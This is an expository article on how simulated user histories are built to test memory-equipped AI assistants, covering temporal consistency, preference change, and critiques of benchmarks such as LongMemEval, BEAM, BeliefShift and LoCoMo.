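# Temporal consistency and preference change in simulated user histories

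## What a simulated user history is

A simulated user history is a series of dated conversations between an invented person and an AI assistant. Researchers produce these histories, mostly with language models, to test assistants with memory, which retain what a user told them in one conversation for use in later ones. The assistant receives the whole series and then answers questions about the person, such as where she lives now or how long she has had her job. Since people move house, change their minds and misspeak, a good history must keep each fact about the person the same until something happens to change it.

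### Why the users are invented

Researchers have collected only a few real conversations with consent, though these would seem to be better material than simulated ones. Real conversations are private, and Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *RealCompanion* that they are held by the companies whose products people talk to. Behnam and colleagues released ten people's conversations with an AI companion, 27,218 messages over spans of up to 120 days, after rewording every message to hide who wrote it. Two of the ten relationships account for 73% of the messages. For *MemUse*, Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026) recruited 40 people to talk to an AI diary companion for four months and released the resulting 1,872 sessions, each a single dated conversation.

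Collecting transcripts from more volunteers would not reveal what each person wanted or when that changed, because a transcript records only what the person typed. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, describe this problem in terms of a user state, which is the set of facts and preferences true of the user at a given time. Nobody observes the state directly, and one history can fit several different sequences of states. For example, if a man asks for running routes all spring and stops in summer, he may have given up running, or he may have learned the routes. A benchmark (a standard set of test questions) needs an answer key, but his transcript does not show whether he still runs. Li and colleagues instead simulate users by fixing the sequence of user states first and generating the conversations from it, so they know the right answer to every question.

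Behnam and colleagues built an answer key for real people. Language models extracted claims about each person, along with the messages that support each claim and the period over which it held, and human auditors checked the results. This seems workable for things a person stated, but a claim about a change of taste that the person never mentioned is still someone's interpretation of the evidence.

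Real users also seldom refer back to earlier conversations. Sumida and colleagues found 147 moments at which the user or the assistant drew on an earlier session, about one for every 73 user messages, and four months of conversation yielded 72 test items. In a random sample from the ten companion users, only 3.4% of messages depended on anything outside the current thread. People who write a simulated history can include as much test material as they like. Behnam and colleagues criticize generated dialogues for this, saying that nearly every message depends on earlier conversation. The criticism fits some benchmarks better than others. By Sumida and colleagues' count, 24% of user turns in LoCoMo, an early benchmark of long generated dialogues, have a test question attached, compared with 0.4% in *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), where a few relevant conversations are hidden among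 dozens of irrelevant ones.

### The parts of a history

A program called a generator produces the history. It usually starts from a persona, a short description of the invented person's age, occupation, town and habits. *Personalize-then-Store* (2026) takes its 20 personas from a ready-made collection, gives each a "life skeleton" and a timeline of events, and writes the conversations last. The events matter because facts about a person last for very different lengths of time. *Fortunate Recall* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) gives the example of a user's ethnicity, current food preference and dentist appointment from six months ago, which an assistant may well keep in the same store.

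*AMemGym* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to connect the parts of a simulated history. The process starts with a persona, and the questions are written first. A language model then identifies what an assistant would need to know about the user to answer each question well, such as the user's level of experience, and merges these items into one list of variables, each with a fixed set of possible values. The generator simulates a number of periods (ten in the basic version) and uses a life event to explain the values that change from one period to the next. For each period, it writes opening lines that reveal a few of the current values without stating them outright. Finally, it writes a separate answer to each question for each combination of values that the question depends on. The same question can therefore be asked after every period, and the right answer changes whenever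 the relevant values do.

Turning such a plan into talk is the job of the user simulator, a language model with instructions to write the user's side of the conversation. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* gives essentially this definition, and *SimulatorArena* (2025) puts it in symbols. At turn $t$ the simulator $\pi_u$ produces a message

$$y_u^t \sim \pi_u(\cdot \mid I_u, S_u, H_{t-1}),$$

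where $I_u$ is information about the user, $S_u$ is the style in which the user writes, and $H_{t-1}$ is the conversation so far. That formula describes a single conversation. If last month's session is to have any bearing on today's, the generator has to put the relevant facts into $I_u$, or lengthen $H$ until it includes the earlier sessions. Anything it leaves out, the simulator may invent afresh.

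The instructions can be simple. Wu and colleagues give the model a passage of background and one fact to convey, ask for messages of one or two simple sentences, and forbid it to be enthusiastic or to thank the assistant. They also ask it to convey the fact indirectly. For example, a user who has bought a car asks for help with car insurance and mentions the car in passing.

Evidence sessions contain information needed to answer a question, and the remaining sessions are filler, included to add length. Histories vary widely in length. *EngramaBench* (2026) has five personas with 20 conversations each. *HorizonBench* has 360 users, each with six months of conversation totaling about 163,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The longer version of *LongMemEval* has up to 500 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens per question.

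### The test item and its delivery

Several later benchmarks take *LongMemEval* as a point of comparison, and its form of a test item is a convenient one. Each of its 500 items has four parts, $(\mathbf{S}, q, t_q, a)$:

- $\mathbf{S} = [(t_1, S_1), \ldots, (t_N, S_N)]$, the sessions in order from earliest to latest, each with its date;
- $q$, the question, in the user's own voice;
- $t_q$, the date of the question, which by definition falls after the last session;
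- $a$, the answer, either a short phrase or, where the question is open-ended, a description of what a good reply would contain.

In one item in a copy of the data on Hugging Face, the user asks on 10 April 2023 what the first problem was with a new car after its first service. The expected answer is that the GPS system did not work. One of the three evidence sessions is also dated 10 April, but in it the user mentions having had the car serviced on 15 March. An assistant may need to know both when the user mentioned an event and when it happened.

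Assistants rarely reply in the exact words of the answer key, so most benchmarks of this kind use an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a reply matches the key. Wu and colleagues give GPT-4o the question, the correct answer and the reply, and ask it for a yes or no. Their instructions vary by question type. When a fact about the user has changed, a reply may mention the old value as long as it gives the new one as the answer. When the question asks for a number of days, a reply that is off by one still passes. Wu and colleagues report more than 97% agreement between this judge and human experts.

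The sessions reach the assistant one at a time, and the assistant stores what it can before the question arrives. Cheng and colleagues distinguish assistants that keep the raw text in the context window (the text a model can read at once), assistants that put it in an external index and search it, and assistants that have a language model write notes, which are kept either in the window or outside it. A tester can also skip storage and paste the entire history before the question. Scores can differ greatly between these methods. In August 2024 Wu and colleagues had people type short histories into ChatGPT, which at the time offered its memory only through its web page. ChatGPT running on GPT-4o answered 58% of 97 questions correctly, while the same model given the full text answered 92%. Products have changed a good deal since then, but a score still means little without a description of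 how the assistant received the history.

All of this assumes a finished transcript, in which the assistant is not the one under test. Cheng and colleagues object that such a test ignores the consequences of the tested assistant's own replies, so they have the user simulator talk to it live. No two assistants then get quite the same history. *EvalMem* (2026) limits these differences by opening each session with the same line for every system and requiring the simulator to bring out all the necessary facts. Its questions go through a read-only channel, so answering them adds nothing to memory. Live conversation probably also demands more of the simulator, which has to respond in character to replies that nobody has read in advance.

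### Nadia

Take an invented user, Nadia, with five sessions in 2025.

| Session date | What Nadia says |
|---|---|
| Monday 13 January | She is 34, lives in Leeds and is vegetarian. |
| Wednesday 5 March | She starts a job in Bristol "next Monday". |
| Sunday 20 April | She asks for a steak recipe. |
| Monday 2 June | She has been in the job about three months. |
| Tuesday 15 July | She has lived in Bristol all her life. |

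The questions come on Monday 1 September.

The start date of Nadia's job is fairly easy to work out. "Next Monday", said on Wednesday 5 March, most naturally means 10 March, and her remark on 2 June, exactly twelve weeks later, fits that date. By 1 September she has been there 25 weeks, or nearly six months, unless she has left without mentioning it. In the four-part form, $\mathbf{S}$ is the five sessions, $q$ is "How long have I been in my job?", $t_q$ is 1 September 2025 and $a$ is "nearly six months". If she asks on 1 October instead, the answer becomes nearly seven months, although the sessions are the same. An assistant that repeats "about three months" from the June session gives the wrong answer even though it found the relevant sentence.

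Her age is harder to work out. If she is 34 on 13 January 2025, she was born between 14 January 1990 and 13 January 1991, so on 1 September she could be 34 or 35. An answer key that says "34" would be wrong for well over half of the possible birthdays.

It is also unclear whether Nadia moved from Leeds to Bristol. She never mentions a move, so a reader cannot date one. Her job in Bristol makes a move likely, because Leeds is too far away for a daily commute, but she might work remotely. Her statement on 15 July that she has lived in Bristol all her life cannot be literally true if she lived in Leeds in January. A reader might reasonably believe that she lives in Bristol now and disbelieve "all her life", but that is a guess. The steak is also ambiguous, because she does not say who will eat it and says nothing more about her diet.

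Nadia's author may have a record of all this, including a moving date, a guest for Sunday lunch, and the dates between which each fact holds. That record determines the correct answers, but the assistant sees only the sessions, so a fair question must be answerable from them. *EvalMem* checks that the evidence alone is enough to answer each of its 962 questions.

### Accidental conflict and the implausibly fixed user

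Suppose nobody planned the sentence of 15 July. The simulator's instructions mentioned Bristol but not Leeds, so it made up a childhood to match. Nadia's history now contains an accidental conflict. If the answer key has Leeds as her home in January, an assistant loses the mark for believing her July statement. Worse, the accident looks identical to a deliberate test of how assistants handle such statements, and a reader could distinguish the two only by checking the generator's record.

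Wu and colleagues chose their filler sessions to avoid conflicts with the evidence, but in September 2025, almost a year after the first release, they had to clean the sessions further because some interfered with the correctness of answers. *DolphinBench* (2026) checks facts against source messages but acknowledges that inconsistencies may remain in its histories.

A history can also fail by containing no changes. If Nadia stayed in Leeds, kept her old job and never asked about steak, every fact from January would still be correct in September, and an assistant that stored only the first thing it heard on each subject would get full marks. Li and colleagues write that models and benchmarks commonly treat preferences as fixed traits. Behnam and colleagues go further and claim that a scripted history "never revises itself", so that nothing said in month nine alters what month four established.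 This is true of many histories but not all. *HorizonBench*, one of the two works they cite for the claim, has users whose preferences change by design, as Behnam and colleagues themselves describe a page later. Histories can end up without changes because the simplest way to prevent accidental conflict is to forbid the simulator to depart from the persona, and following that rule produces a user who never changes. To let Nadia change, the generator needs a record of which departures it intended and when each one took effect.

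## Telling a change from a correction, an exception and a contradiction

A history is consistent if at least one possible life course makes every statement true on the date the user made it. In symbols, each thing Nadia says about herself is a pair $(t_i, \varphi_i)$, where $t_i$ is the session date and $\varphi_i$ is the claim. A possible life course $u$ gives her state on every date, and the history is consistent if some $u$ satisfies every $\varphi_i$ at $t_i$.

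### Why consistency needs rules

Almost any history satisfies this definition. Suppose Nadia says on Monday that she lives in Leeds and is 34, on Tuesday that she lives in Lima and is 19, and on Wednesday that she lives in Leeds again and is 52. Each claim is only about the day she makes it, so a reader can accept them all by assuming that her city and age changed from day to day. If any fact may change at any time, a change can explain any conflict except one between claims made on the same day.

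Some claims cover more than one day. When Nadia says on 15 July that she has lived in Bristol all her life, the claim covers every day since her birth, including 13 January, when she said she lived in Leeds. No life course satisfies both claims, so they conflict even under the weak definition.

For claims about a single day, consistency depends on rules about what may change and how fast. If $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of life courses that the rules permit, a history is consistent under those rules when some $u \in \mathcal{U}$ satisfies every claim. The rules might be that a date of birth never changes, that age rises by one on each birthday, and that nobody moves between continents and back in three days. Under these rules, the history with Nadia's day in Lima is inconsistent. Two benchmark authors who choose different rules can disagree about whether the same transcript contains a contradiction.

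Most of the rules are also a matter of degree. Suppose that people like Nadia move to another city once every five years on average. The chance of at least one move in the six months between her January and July sessions is then

$$1 - e^{-0.2 \times 0.5} \approx 9.5\%.$$

If 1% of statements about a person's home city are slips, a new city is much more likely to mean a move than a slip when the sessions are far apart. When they are only two days apart, the chance of a move falls to about 0.1%, and a slip becomes the more likely explanation. These rates are made up, but anyone deciding whether Nadia moved or misspoke relies on similar estimates.

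### Validity intervals and volatility

A validity interval is the period during which a fact about the user is true. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) gives one to every fact in an invented user's life before any conversation exists. The interval for Nadia's job starts on 10 March 2025 and has no end yet. She first mentions the job on 5 March, so the session date is five days before the event date. An assistant that lists the job as current on 7 March is wrong.

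A statement usually reveals one point inside the interval, but not its start or end. Nadia's statement on 13 January shows that she lived in Leeds that day, but not when she arrived or how long she stayed.

Spencer also puts each fact in one of five volatility classes: permanent, durable, slow-changing, transient and ephemeral. Nadia's date of birth would be permanent, her home city durable or slow-changing, and a cold transient or ephemeral. Like the moving rate above, the class indicates how readily to accept a conflicting statement as a change. It also indicates how long to trust a statement that nothing contradicts. If Nadia mentioned a cold in January, an assistant should not assume in September that she still has it, even if she never reported getting better. Spencer's benchmark includes questions about states that have expired in this way.

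Memory systems often put facts in the wrong class. Spencer compared such systems' records with the scripted facts behind the conversations and found that the systems had put 120 of 161 facts (75%) in the expected class. In one failure, a system filed a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health, a slot that holds one value at a time. When the user later caught a cold, the system replaced the allergy with the cold.

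The replacement rule worked as its designer intended, since a newer state of health normally replaces an older one. The mistake was to treat the two facts as mutually exclusive, when a person can have an allergy and a cold at once. Keeping the old value would help little, because the assistant would then list the allergy as a past condition. A memory system therefore has to check whether two facts exclude each other before it checks which is newer.

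### Six explanations for a conflict

Nadia says in January that she is vegetarian, then asks for a steak recipe on 20 April. If the steak is for a guest, there is no conflict. If it is for her, one more sentence from her could clarify what happened. The table gives such a sentence for each of six cases, two of which concern her home rather than her diet.

| Case | What Nadia adds | Was the January statement true then? | Is it true now? | What the assistant should do |
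|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed fact | "I moved to Bristol on 1 March." | Yes | No | Replace Leeds, but keep it as a past address |
| Changed preference | "I went back to eating meat in February." | Yes | No | Replace the diet, but keep the old one as past |
| Correction | "When I said vegetarian, I meant my flatmate." | No | No | Replace the diet for the whole period |
| One-off exception | "It's Easter, so I'm having steak just this once." | Yes | Yes | Keep the old diet |
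| Preference that depends on context | "I eat meat at my parents' house, never at home." | In part | In part | Keep both, each with its condition |
| Self-contradiction | "I've lived in Bristol all my life." | Unclear | Probably not | Ask, if the answer depends on it |

**A changed fact** is easy to recognize when the user names an event and a date. Otherwise, a reader has to judge whether that kind of fact changes that quickly and whether later sessions agree with the new value. If Nadia mentioned a Bristol dentist in May and a Bristol landlord in June, her move to Bristol would be nearly certain even if she never announced it.

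The assistant should then use Bristol for anything about the present and keep Leeds for questions about the past. Shi, Tang and Tung (2026), in *A-TMA*, give the example of a former address, which correctly answers where the user used to live but is the wrong place to send a package. They mark each stored record as active, superseded, transition (a record of the change itself) or unknown, and show these marks to the model that writes the answer. Adding the marks and a matching search step to Graphiti/Zep, an existing memory system, raised accuracy from 48% to 72% on their benchmark of 800 questions about current and past values. The gains varied between memory systems.

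How a system stores the old value can matter too. Spencer found that a store with separate dated entries for old and new values correctly answered 72 of 81 questions about the past, while a store that mentioned the old value in a phrase inside the new record answered 79. Spencer suggests this is because separate entries expose the answering model to outdated values again.

**A changed preference** leaves weaker evidence than a move does. A move happens on a particular day and rules out the old address, but a taste may fade over months, and a person can act against it once and still have it. If Nadia says she eats meat again, the assistant can replace the old diet immediately. If she only asks for a steak recipe, it should wait for more such requests or ask her. The assistant should probably require more evidence before dropping "vegetarian" than before adding it, because booking a steakhouse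 for a vegetarian does more harm than suggesting lentils to someone who now eats meat.

**A correction** replaces the old value, as a change does, but it also applies to the past. If Nadia asks, "Was I vegetarian in January?", the answer is yes after a change and no after a correction. The corrected value has a recent session date, but its validity interval starts before the mistake. The assistant must also discard anything it inferred from the mistaken value.

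The best evidence of a correction is a reference to the earlier statement, as in "when I said" or "I meant". The word "actually" is less reliable, since "actually, I eat meat" could introduce either a correction or a change. None of the four marks that Shi and colleagues use is for a record that was never true. If a system marked the mistaken diet as superseded, it would still give that diet as the answer to questions about January.

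**A one-off exception** should not change the standing preference. The user may say "just this once" or name an occasion, and a later return to the old habit confirms that the request was an exception. Nadia's real history contains no such return. The steak request is still worth remembering as an event on 20 April, since she may ask in the summer for "that recipe from Easter".

**A preference that depends on context** cannot be told from an exception after only one occasion, unless the user explains it. The evidence for such a preference is repetition under the same condition, for example if Nadia asks for meat again before another visit to her parents. Shi and colleagues allow for this by keeping both records active where the two can coexist, or by attaching a "scoped exception" where the new fact holds only under a condition. When Nadia next asks for a dinner recipe, the assistant needs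 to know where she will be eating, and should ask if she has not said.

A conflict between two statements is a **self-contradiction** if a reader has ruled out the other explanations. Nadia's July statement qualifies, though she may have been exaggerating, or she may have been wrong in January and be correcting herself without saying so. The assistant cannot tell which, so it makes sense to ask if the answer to her question depends on it. The answer to "How long have I lived here?" does, but the answer to "Which city do I live in?" hardly does, since she lives in Bristol now under every likely explanation.

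### The contradictions planted in BEAM

Some benchmarks include deliberate contradictions. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) introduces BEAM, a set of 100 generated conversations of roughly 100,000 to 10 million tokens. Each conversation has 20 questions, two of them about contradictions. A language model first writes a dated plan of the user's project or life. GPT-4.1 then adds three points to each stage of the plan, aimed at contradictions, updates and standing instructions, before the conversation is generated. People check the candidate questions and discard invalid ones.

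One published plan describes a secretary named John Brooks, who automates his social media posts. In the entry for 1 March 2024, he has connected his program to Twitter and stored the access keys. Another point in the same entry, labelled "Logical Contradiction", is that he has never registered a Twitter developer account or created a Twitter app.

A reply to such an item earns full marks only if it states that there is contradictory information, mentions one claim, mentions the other, and asks which is correct. An LLM judge scores each of these four criteria 0, 0.5 or 1, and the item's score is the average of the four.

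A key of this kind has to rule out the possibility that the user simply changed, which depends on the order of the statements. In another published example, a property investor asks, "Have I ever attended any real estate webinars or investor meetups?" According to the model answer, the investor claimed never to have attended any but also mentioned attending a webinar on rental housing in Turkey. If the webinar came up first, the later "never" contradicts it. If the "never" came first, the investor attended a first webinar afterwards, both statements were true when made, and the right answer is yes. The model answer doesn't give dates or mention the order. The human checkers may have removed items where the "never" came first, but the four criteria that Tavakoli and colleagues list for a valid item don't mention dates or order either.

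An assistant that correctly recognized that the two claims are compatible in this order would lose marks. The reply "You hadn't when we first talked, but you have since attended one on Turkey" mentions both claims and could earn about half the score. To earn the rest, the assistant would have to report a contradiction and ask a question that the dates already answer.

In John Brooks's case, the shared date makes a change less likely. He could hardly have used access keys on 1 March unless somebody had registered an account. But a colleague might have registered it, in which case his "never" would also be true.

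BEAM treats other conflicts as changes. The same investor seems to have started with $50,000 of capital and later raised it to $60,000. When asked for the updated amount, the assistant is expected to answer $60,000 without requesting clarification. The plan labels one conflict an update and another a contradiction, but the assistant never sees the labels. The expected behavior is therefore fair only if the conversation's wording and dates show which conflict is which. They do in John Brooks's plan, where a project deadline "was adjusted" to 5 April.

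In the main comparison by Tavakoli and colleagues, four models, all since superseded, never scored above 0.053 out of 1 on contradiction items. This held at all four conversation lengths, and whether the models read the conversation directly, searched it, or used a memory system that Tavakoli and colleagues had designed. The same models did far better at declining to answer questions for which the conversation held no evidence, often scoring above 0.6.

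Tavakoli and colleagues found two common causes of errors in their own memory system. Sometimes the search returned only one side of the contradiction, and sometimes the model saw both sides but favored one because of its position or frequency. Poor search cannot be the whole explanation, since models that read the shortest conversations in full scored between 0.006 and 0.031.

A failure to ask for clarification cannot explain such low scores either. A reply that fully met one of the four criteria would earn 0.25, so an average of 0.053 means that at most about a fifth of replies fully met any of them. Most replies apparently got no full credit for mentioning either claim. Perhaps the models gave short answers such as "No, you haven't", which the judge did not count as mentioning what the user had said. The result shows that these models rarely flagged a conflict unprompted, but it is weaker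 evidence that they could not recognize one or that they were wrong to answer without asking.

Two annotators also rated the conversations, which included the contradictions, 4.53 out of 5 for "coherence and flow". They read samples from each conversation and judged whether each turn followed naturally from the last, so a high rating is not evidence that a user's facts agree across months.

### Changes of opinion in BeliefShift

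Opinions make planted contradictions harder to defend, because a person may drop an opinion at any time. Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026), in *BeliefShift*, assembled 2,400 histories of 10 to 50 sessions about health, politics, personal values and products. People wrote 40% of them and a language model wrote the rest. At each boundary between sessions, the generator applies one of four operators:

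- **stability**, where the opinion stays the same;
- **evidence-driven revision**, where new information changes it;
- **contradiction**, where the user takes a position that conflicts with an earlier session;
- **drift susceptibility**, where there is no new information but the conversation gives the assistant room to nudge the user.

Annotators then record the user's stance at the end of each session as a vector $\mathbf{b}_t \in [-1, 1]^d$, with one number for each aspect of the topic, such as trust in vaccines.

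These labels do not exclude a change of mind. The sequence $\mathbf{b}_1, \ldots, \mathbf{b}_T$ is a sequence of user states that fits what the user said in each session, so the history is consistent by the weak definition even where the generator planted a contradiction. An automatic filter removes logically impossible sequences, but the example Myakala and colleagues give has opposed positions within a single session. The labels distinguish a revision from a contradiction by whether the session introduced new evidence. A user who read an article on the train, changed her mind and did not mention the article would count as contradicting herself.

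The scoring is more lenient than BEAM's. Human evaluators give full credit to a reply that acknowledges the conflict with an earlier session and tries to reconcile the two positions, and partial credit to one that acknowledges the conflict only implicitly. A reply such as "It sounds as though your view has changed" could presumably earn full credit, which seems right.

However, these results cannot be taken as a measure of how well models notice conflicts between sessions. When seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, received the current session and five retrieved earlier ones, they scored between 0.58 and 0.81 on contradictions. With the current session alone, they still scored between 0.51 and 0.74. A model that has not seen the earlier sessions cannot detect that the user contradicted them, unless the user brings up the old opinion again. Myakala and colleagues do not explain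 these scores. They also describe one prompt for all models, which asks for the user's stance as a list of numbers and leaves no obvious place to acknowledge a contradiction.

A related problem affects their measure of whether a model resists drift. For the set $\mathcal{S}_d$ of sessions with no new evidence, they compare the change in the model's estimate, $\hat{\mathbf{b}}_t - \hat{\mathbf{b}}_{t-1}$, with the change in the annotators' label. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

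$$\text{DCS} = 1 - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}_d|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{S}_d} \cos\left(\hat{\mathbf{b}}_t - \hat{\mathbf{b}}_{t-1},\; \mathbf{b}_t - \mathbf{b}_{t-1}\right).$$

If the user's opinion stays the same, the label does not move, the sum is zero, and every model scores a perfect 1 whatever it estimates. The reported scores run from 0.57 to 0.81, so the labels must have moved in some of these sessions. In those sessions, a model loses points for correctly following the user, because its score falls when its estimate moves in the same direction as the label.

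This casts doubt on the paper's main finding, a trade-off between following real changes and resisting drift. With retrieved sessions, GPT-4o scored 0.83 for following revisions and 0.61 for resisting drift, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74 and 0.81. The models may differ in this way, but even if they didn't, the formula would penalize a model that follows its user closely.

A change of mind cannot explain a contradiction between two statements of opinion if the later one also covers the time of the earlier one. A user who supports a policy in March and opposes it in June may have changed her mind. But if she says in June that she has always opposed it, at least one of her statements is false.

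## How generators keep biographical facts consistent

Two sessions can contradict each other only if both touch on the same fact. A generator can therefore keep a fact such as Nadia's home city consistent in two ways. It can give the writer of each new session the facts from earlier ones, or it can choose such different subjects for the sessions that her home rarely comes up twice. Either way, the text may need checking afterwards, because language models add details nobody asked for.

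### A life plan, a memory and human editors

*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee et al., 2024) presents LoCoMo, a set of generated conversations, each between two invented people who keep in touch for several months. Neither person is an assistant, so the generator has to keep two people's biographical facts consistent instead of one user's.

Each speaker begins as four or five sentences from an older dialogue dataset. GPT-3.5 expands these into a persona with details such as a name, age, job, relatives and habits. Another model then writes up to 25 dated events spread over six to twelve months. It starts with three independent events and adds more in batches of three. Each added event is caused by one or more events already on the list. In the published example, Jack wants to become a hotel manager, so he enrolls in a hotel management course in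 July.

The result is a graph of events, with links from causes to their effects. A cause must have an earlier date than its effect, so a simulated person can't harvest tomatoes before starting their vegetable garden. But the graph contains only events, and most biographical facts are states. It can include a move to Bristol on 1 March, but it has no entry for living in Leeds, the state that the move would end.

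Two language models, one for each speaker, then write the sessions in order. Before a session, each model receives the speaker's persona, a running summary of earlier sessions, and any notes on earlier remarks that a search finds relevant. It also receives the events since the last session. If $G$ is the speaker's event graph, $t_e$ is the date of event $e$, and $t_k$ is the date of session $k$, the events for session $k+1$ are

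$$\{e \in G \mid t_k < t_e < t_{k+1}\}.$$

This selection can leave the model with outdated facts, because it receives each event only once, for the first session after the event, but receives the same persona every time. Suppose Nadia's persona says she lives in Leeds and her graph contains the move of 1 March. The model receives the move for the session of 5 March. For the session of 15 July, it receives the Leeds persona again, but the move is included only if it is still in the summary or the search finds the right note. The summary may well have lost the move by then, because the generator writes each summary from the previous one and the latest session, so a dropped detail can return only if a speaker brings it up again.

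Human annotators then rewrote turns that were inconsistent with another turn or with the events for that session. In one published example, a speaker recalls that her grandmother sent her a postcard from Paris, then says she got it herself from an antique shop. An annotator changed the second remark to say that the grandmother got it from the antique shop.

The annotators changed nearly 15% of the turns, but this figure includes edits that didn't correct a model contradicting itself. For example, they added context to some turns so that a shared picture made sense. They changed one speaker's "photoshoot last Friday" to a photography workshop to match his event graph.

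The figure may not describe the data now in use, either. Maharana and colleagues already gave it in the first version of their paper, from February 2024, which describes 50 conversations averaging 305 turns. The version they presented at ACL in August has ten conversations, averaging 588 turns over 27 sessions. Maharana explained on GitHub that they had kept the longest of the 50. If annotators changed about the same share of turns in those ten, they changed almost 90 per conversation on average, or about three per session.

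Long conversations are also the hardest to correct. An annotator would have to check 351 pairs to compare every session in a 27-session conversation with every other. Contradictions between sessions far apart are presumably the most likely to be missed.

The published editing rules also don't explain how to tell a contradiction from a change, so one annotator might accept an unexplained new city as a move and another might change it back. Annotators had to delete an event from the graph if it never came up in the conversation. This makes the graph agree with the text, but the graph is no longer an independent record of what was supposed to happen.

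### Evidence among unrelated sessions

Wu and colleagues built each *LongMemEval* history around a single question, rather than trying to simulate a whole life, and kept the other content from interfering with that question.

Generation began with a list of 164 user attributes in five categories: demographic information, lifestyle, situational context, life events and belongings. For each attribute, Llama 3 70B wrote background paragraphs full of recent personal facts. The prompt named the attribute but described no particular person, so the cat owner in one paragraph and the car owner in another may have nothing in common.

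Language models then proposed questions and answers based on these paragraphs, roughly 1,000 for each question type. Most were poor, and about 5% made it into the benchmark, usually after experts had rewritten them. The experts split each answer into one or more evidence statements. A model wrote a separate session for each statement, with the background paragraph in its prompt and an instruction to avoid the other statements. Annotators checked that each session contained its own statement and none of the others, and edited about 70% of the sessions.

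The evidence for a question is fairly likely to be consistent, because all of it normally comes from one paragraph about one person and people have read every session. This matters most for questions about updates, where the old and new values have to appear in the right order and in separate sessions.

A quarter of the filler comes from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT and chose to share. Another quarter comes from UltraChat, a collection of generated conversations, and Wu and colleagues simulated the other half from other attributes. A program shuffles the filler together with the evidence sessions, then assigns dates. If the question depends on particular dates, experts have already set them for the evidence sessions, and the program fits the filler around them. Otherwise, the program gives every session a random date in May 2023.

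Wu and colleagues describe the attributes behind the simulated filler as "non-conflicting", and they aimed to avoid information that would invalidate the question. Let $E$ be the evidence and $F_1, \ldots, F_n$ the filler sessions. Each $F_i$ has to be compatible with $E$ to avoid conflicts with the evidence, but the whole history is consistent only if one permitted life course satisfies $E, F_1, \ldots, F_n$ all at once.

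Filler sessions are required not to conflict with the evidence, but they can conflict with each other. The list of attributes includes both "vegetarian or vegan" and "barbecue". If the question is about Nadia's car, a session in which she has been vegan since childhood and one in which she is proud of her smoked brisket can both go into the same history, because neither affects the answer. In a history with three evidence sessions and 47 filler sessions, the requirement covers the 141 pairs of one evidence session and one filler session, but not the 1,081 pairs of filler sessions. About a dozen of the 47 filler sessions would come from ShareGPT, quite possibly from a dozen different people.

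Filler can also make an answer wrong without contradicting the evidence. If the question is how many plants the user bought in spring, and three evidence sessions mention one plant each, the answer is three. A filler session in which she buys a fourth that spring is compatible with all three sessions but makes that answer wrong. The same problem affects questions with a false premise, where the correct answer is that the user never mentioned something. A single mention of it in the filler makes that answer wrong.

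The September 2025 cleaning probably didn't remove contradictions between filler sessions. According to the Hugging Face description, it targeted sessions that interfere with the answers, and filler sessions that contradict each other about unrelated facts don't interfere with them.

Inconsistent biographical facts affect some assistants more than others. If a simulated user has several occupations, an assistant that searches old sessions for one about the user's car will hardly be affected. But an assistant that compiles a profile of the user has to decide which occupation to keep. If it replaces one with another, or uses its limited storage to keep both, its score may drop for a reason that would seldom arise with a real person.

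Assigning dates last can also produce odd timing. In one item in the Hugging Face copy, the user has an evidence session at 01:51 on 28 June 2023 and another at 20:06, then asks the question at 20:07. Few people would finish one conversation and start another within a minute, though the answer doesn't depend on these times.

### Carrying facts forward

*Personalize-then-Store* simulates one person throughout and gives the user simulator part of what has already happened. Its plan divides the user's life into domains such as travel, recipes or personal finance. The user only asks one-off questions in some domains, and in the others works on projects of two to five sessions each, such as planning a honeymoon.

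The plan lists facts that should come out in each project session. Some are lasting facts about the user, and others are decisions or progress that matter only while the project runs. A model writes the plan one domain at a time. It receives the facts it has already used, with an instruction not to repeat them. Including these facts probably prevents some contradictions too, though the instruction is only about duplicates. A model then arranges the project sessions from all domains on a single timeline.

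To write a project session, the generator gives the user simulator four things:

- the persona;
- a description of what is happening in the user's life;
- a summary of the facts established in earlier sessions of the same project;
- the facts planned for the current session.

The simulator receives lasting facts as traits that should show in the user's reactions, and decisions as open questions, because it should not recite the planned facts. For example, if the plan has Nadia choosing a ground-floor flat, the simulator's instructions might describe her as still undecided about which floor she wants, so that she can decide during the conversation.

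After each turn, another language model judges which planned facts the user has revealed so far. The generator adds a gentle reminder of any missing facts to the simulator's next prompt. The session ends once the user has revealed every planned fact and the conversation has reached a minimum length.

This method works well against omissions, because a missing planned fact delays the end of the session. It should also prevent most contradictions within a project. For example, if Nadia chose the ground-floor flat in one session, the summary includes that choice when she asks about curtains in the next.

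The summary doesn't cover contradictions between projects. If Nadia talks about her childhood in Leeds while planning her move, the simulator doesn't receive that remark when it writes a session about a new exercise routine. One-off sessions get no summary or planned facts. Facts that the simulator makes up along the way are the most likely to be contradicted. Facts in the persona are probably the least likely, because the persona is the same in every session.

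The judge would not catch Nadia's statement that she has lived in Bristol all her life, either. It tracks whether planned facts have been revealed, and if the planned fact is that she lives in Bristol, the statement reveals it.

*Personalize-then-Store* reports two quality checks, both carried out by one of its authors and Claude Opus 4.6. In the first, they gave the plans for 100 personas a perfect score for realism, which the raters were instructed to judge partly by looking for major logical contradictions. In the second, they rated 100 sessions for consistency with the plan and for how smoothly the planned facts came up, with an average score of 98.4%. The second check did not compare sessions with each other, so it could miss contradictions between sessions on points that neither plan mentions. A user with 54 sessions, the average in the basic version, has 1,431 pairs of sessions to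 compare.

### Which comes first, the text or the answers

Spencer distinguishes benchmarks by the order in which their makers produce the text and the answers. In conversation-first generation, a person or a model draws questions and answers from existing conversations. In ground-truth-first generation, the makers start with the user's facts and their dates, then derive both the conversations and the answers from them.

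The order of generation determines how an accidental contradiction affects the answer key. With conversation-first generation, whoever writes the key has to notice that two passages give different homes for Nadia in January, then decide which is right. If they have read only one of the passages, the key may be wrong (an outside audit did find errors in LoCoMo's key). With ground-truth-first generation, the key matches the record of her life whatever the conversations contain. A contradiction can still mislead the assistant, but the benchmark's makers can check the record to see which statement was the mistake.

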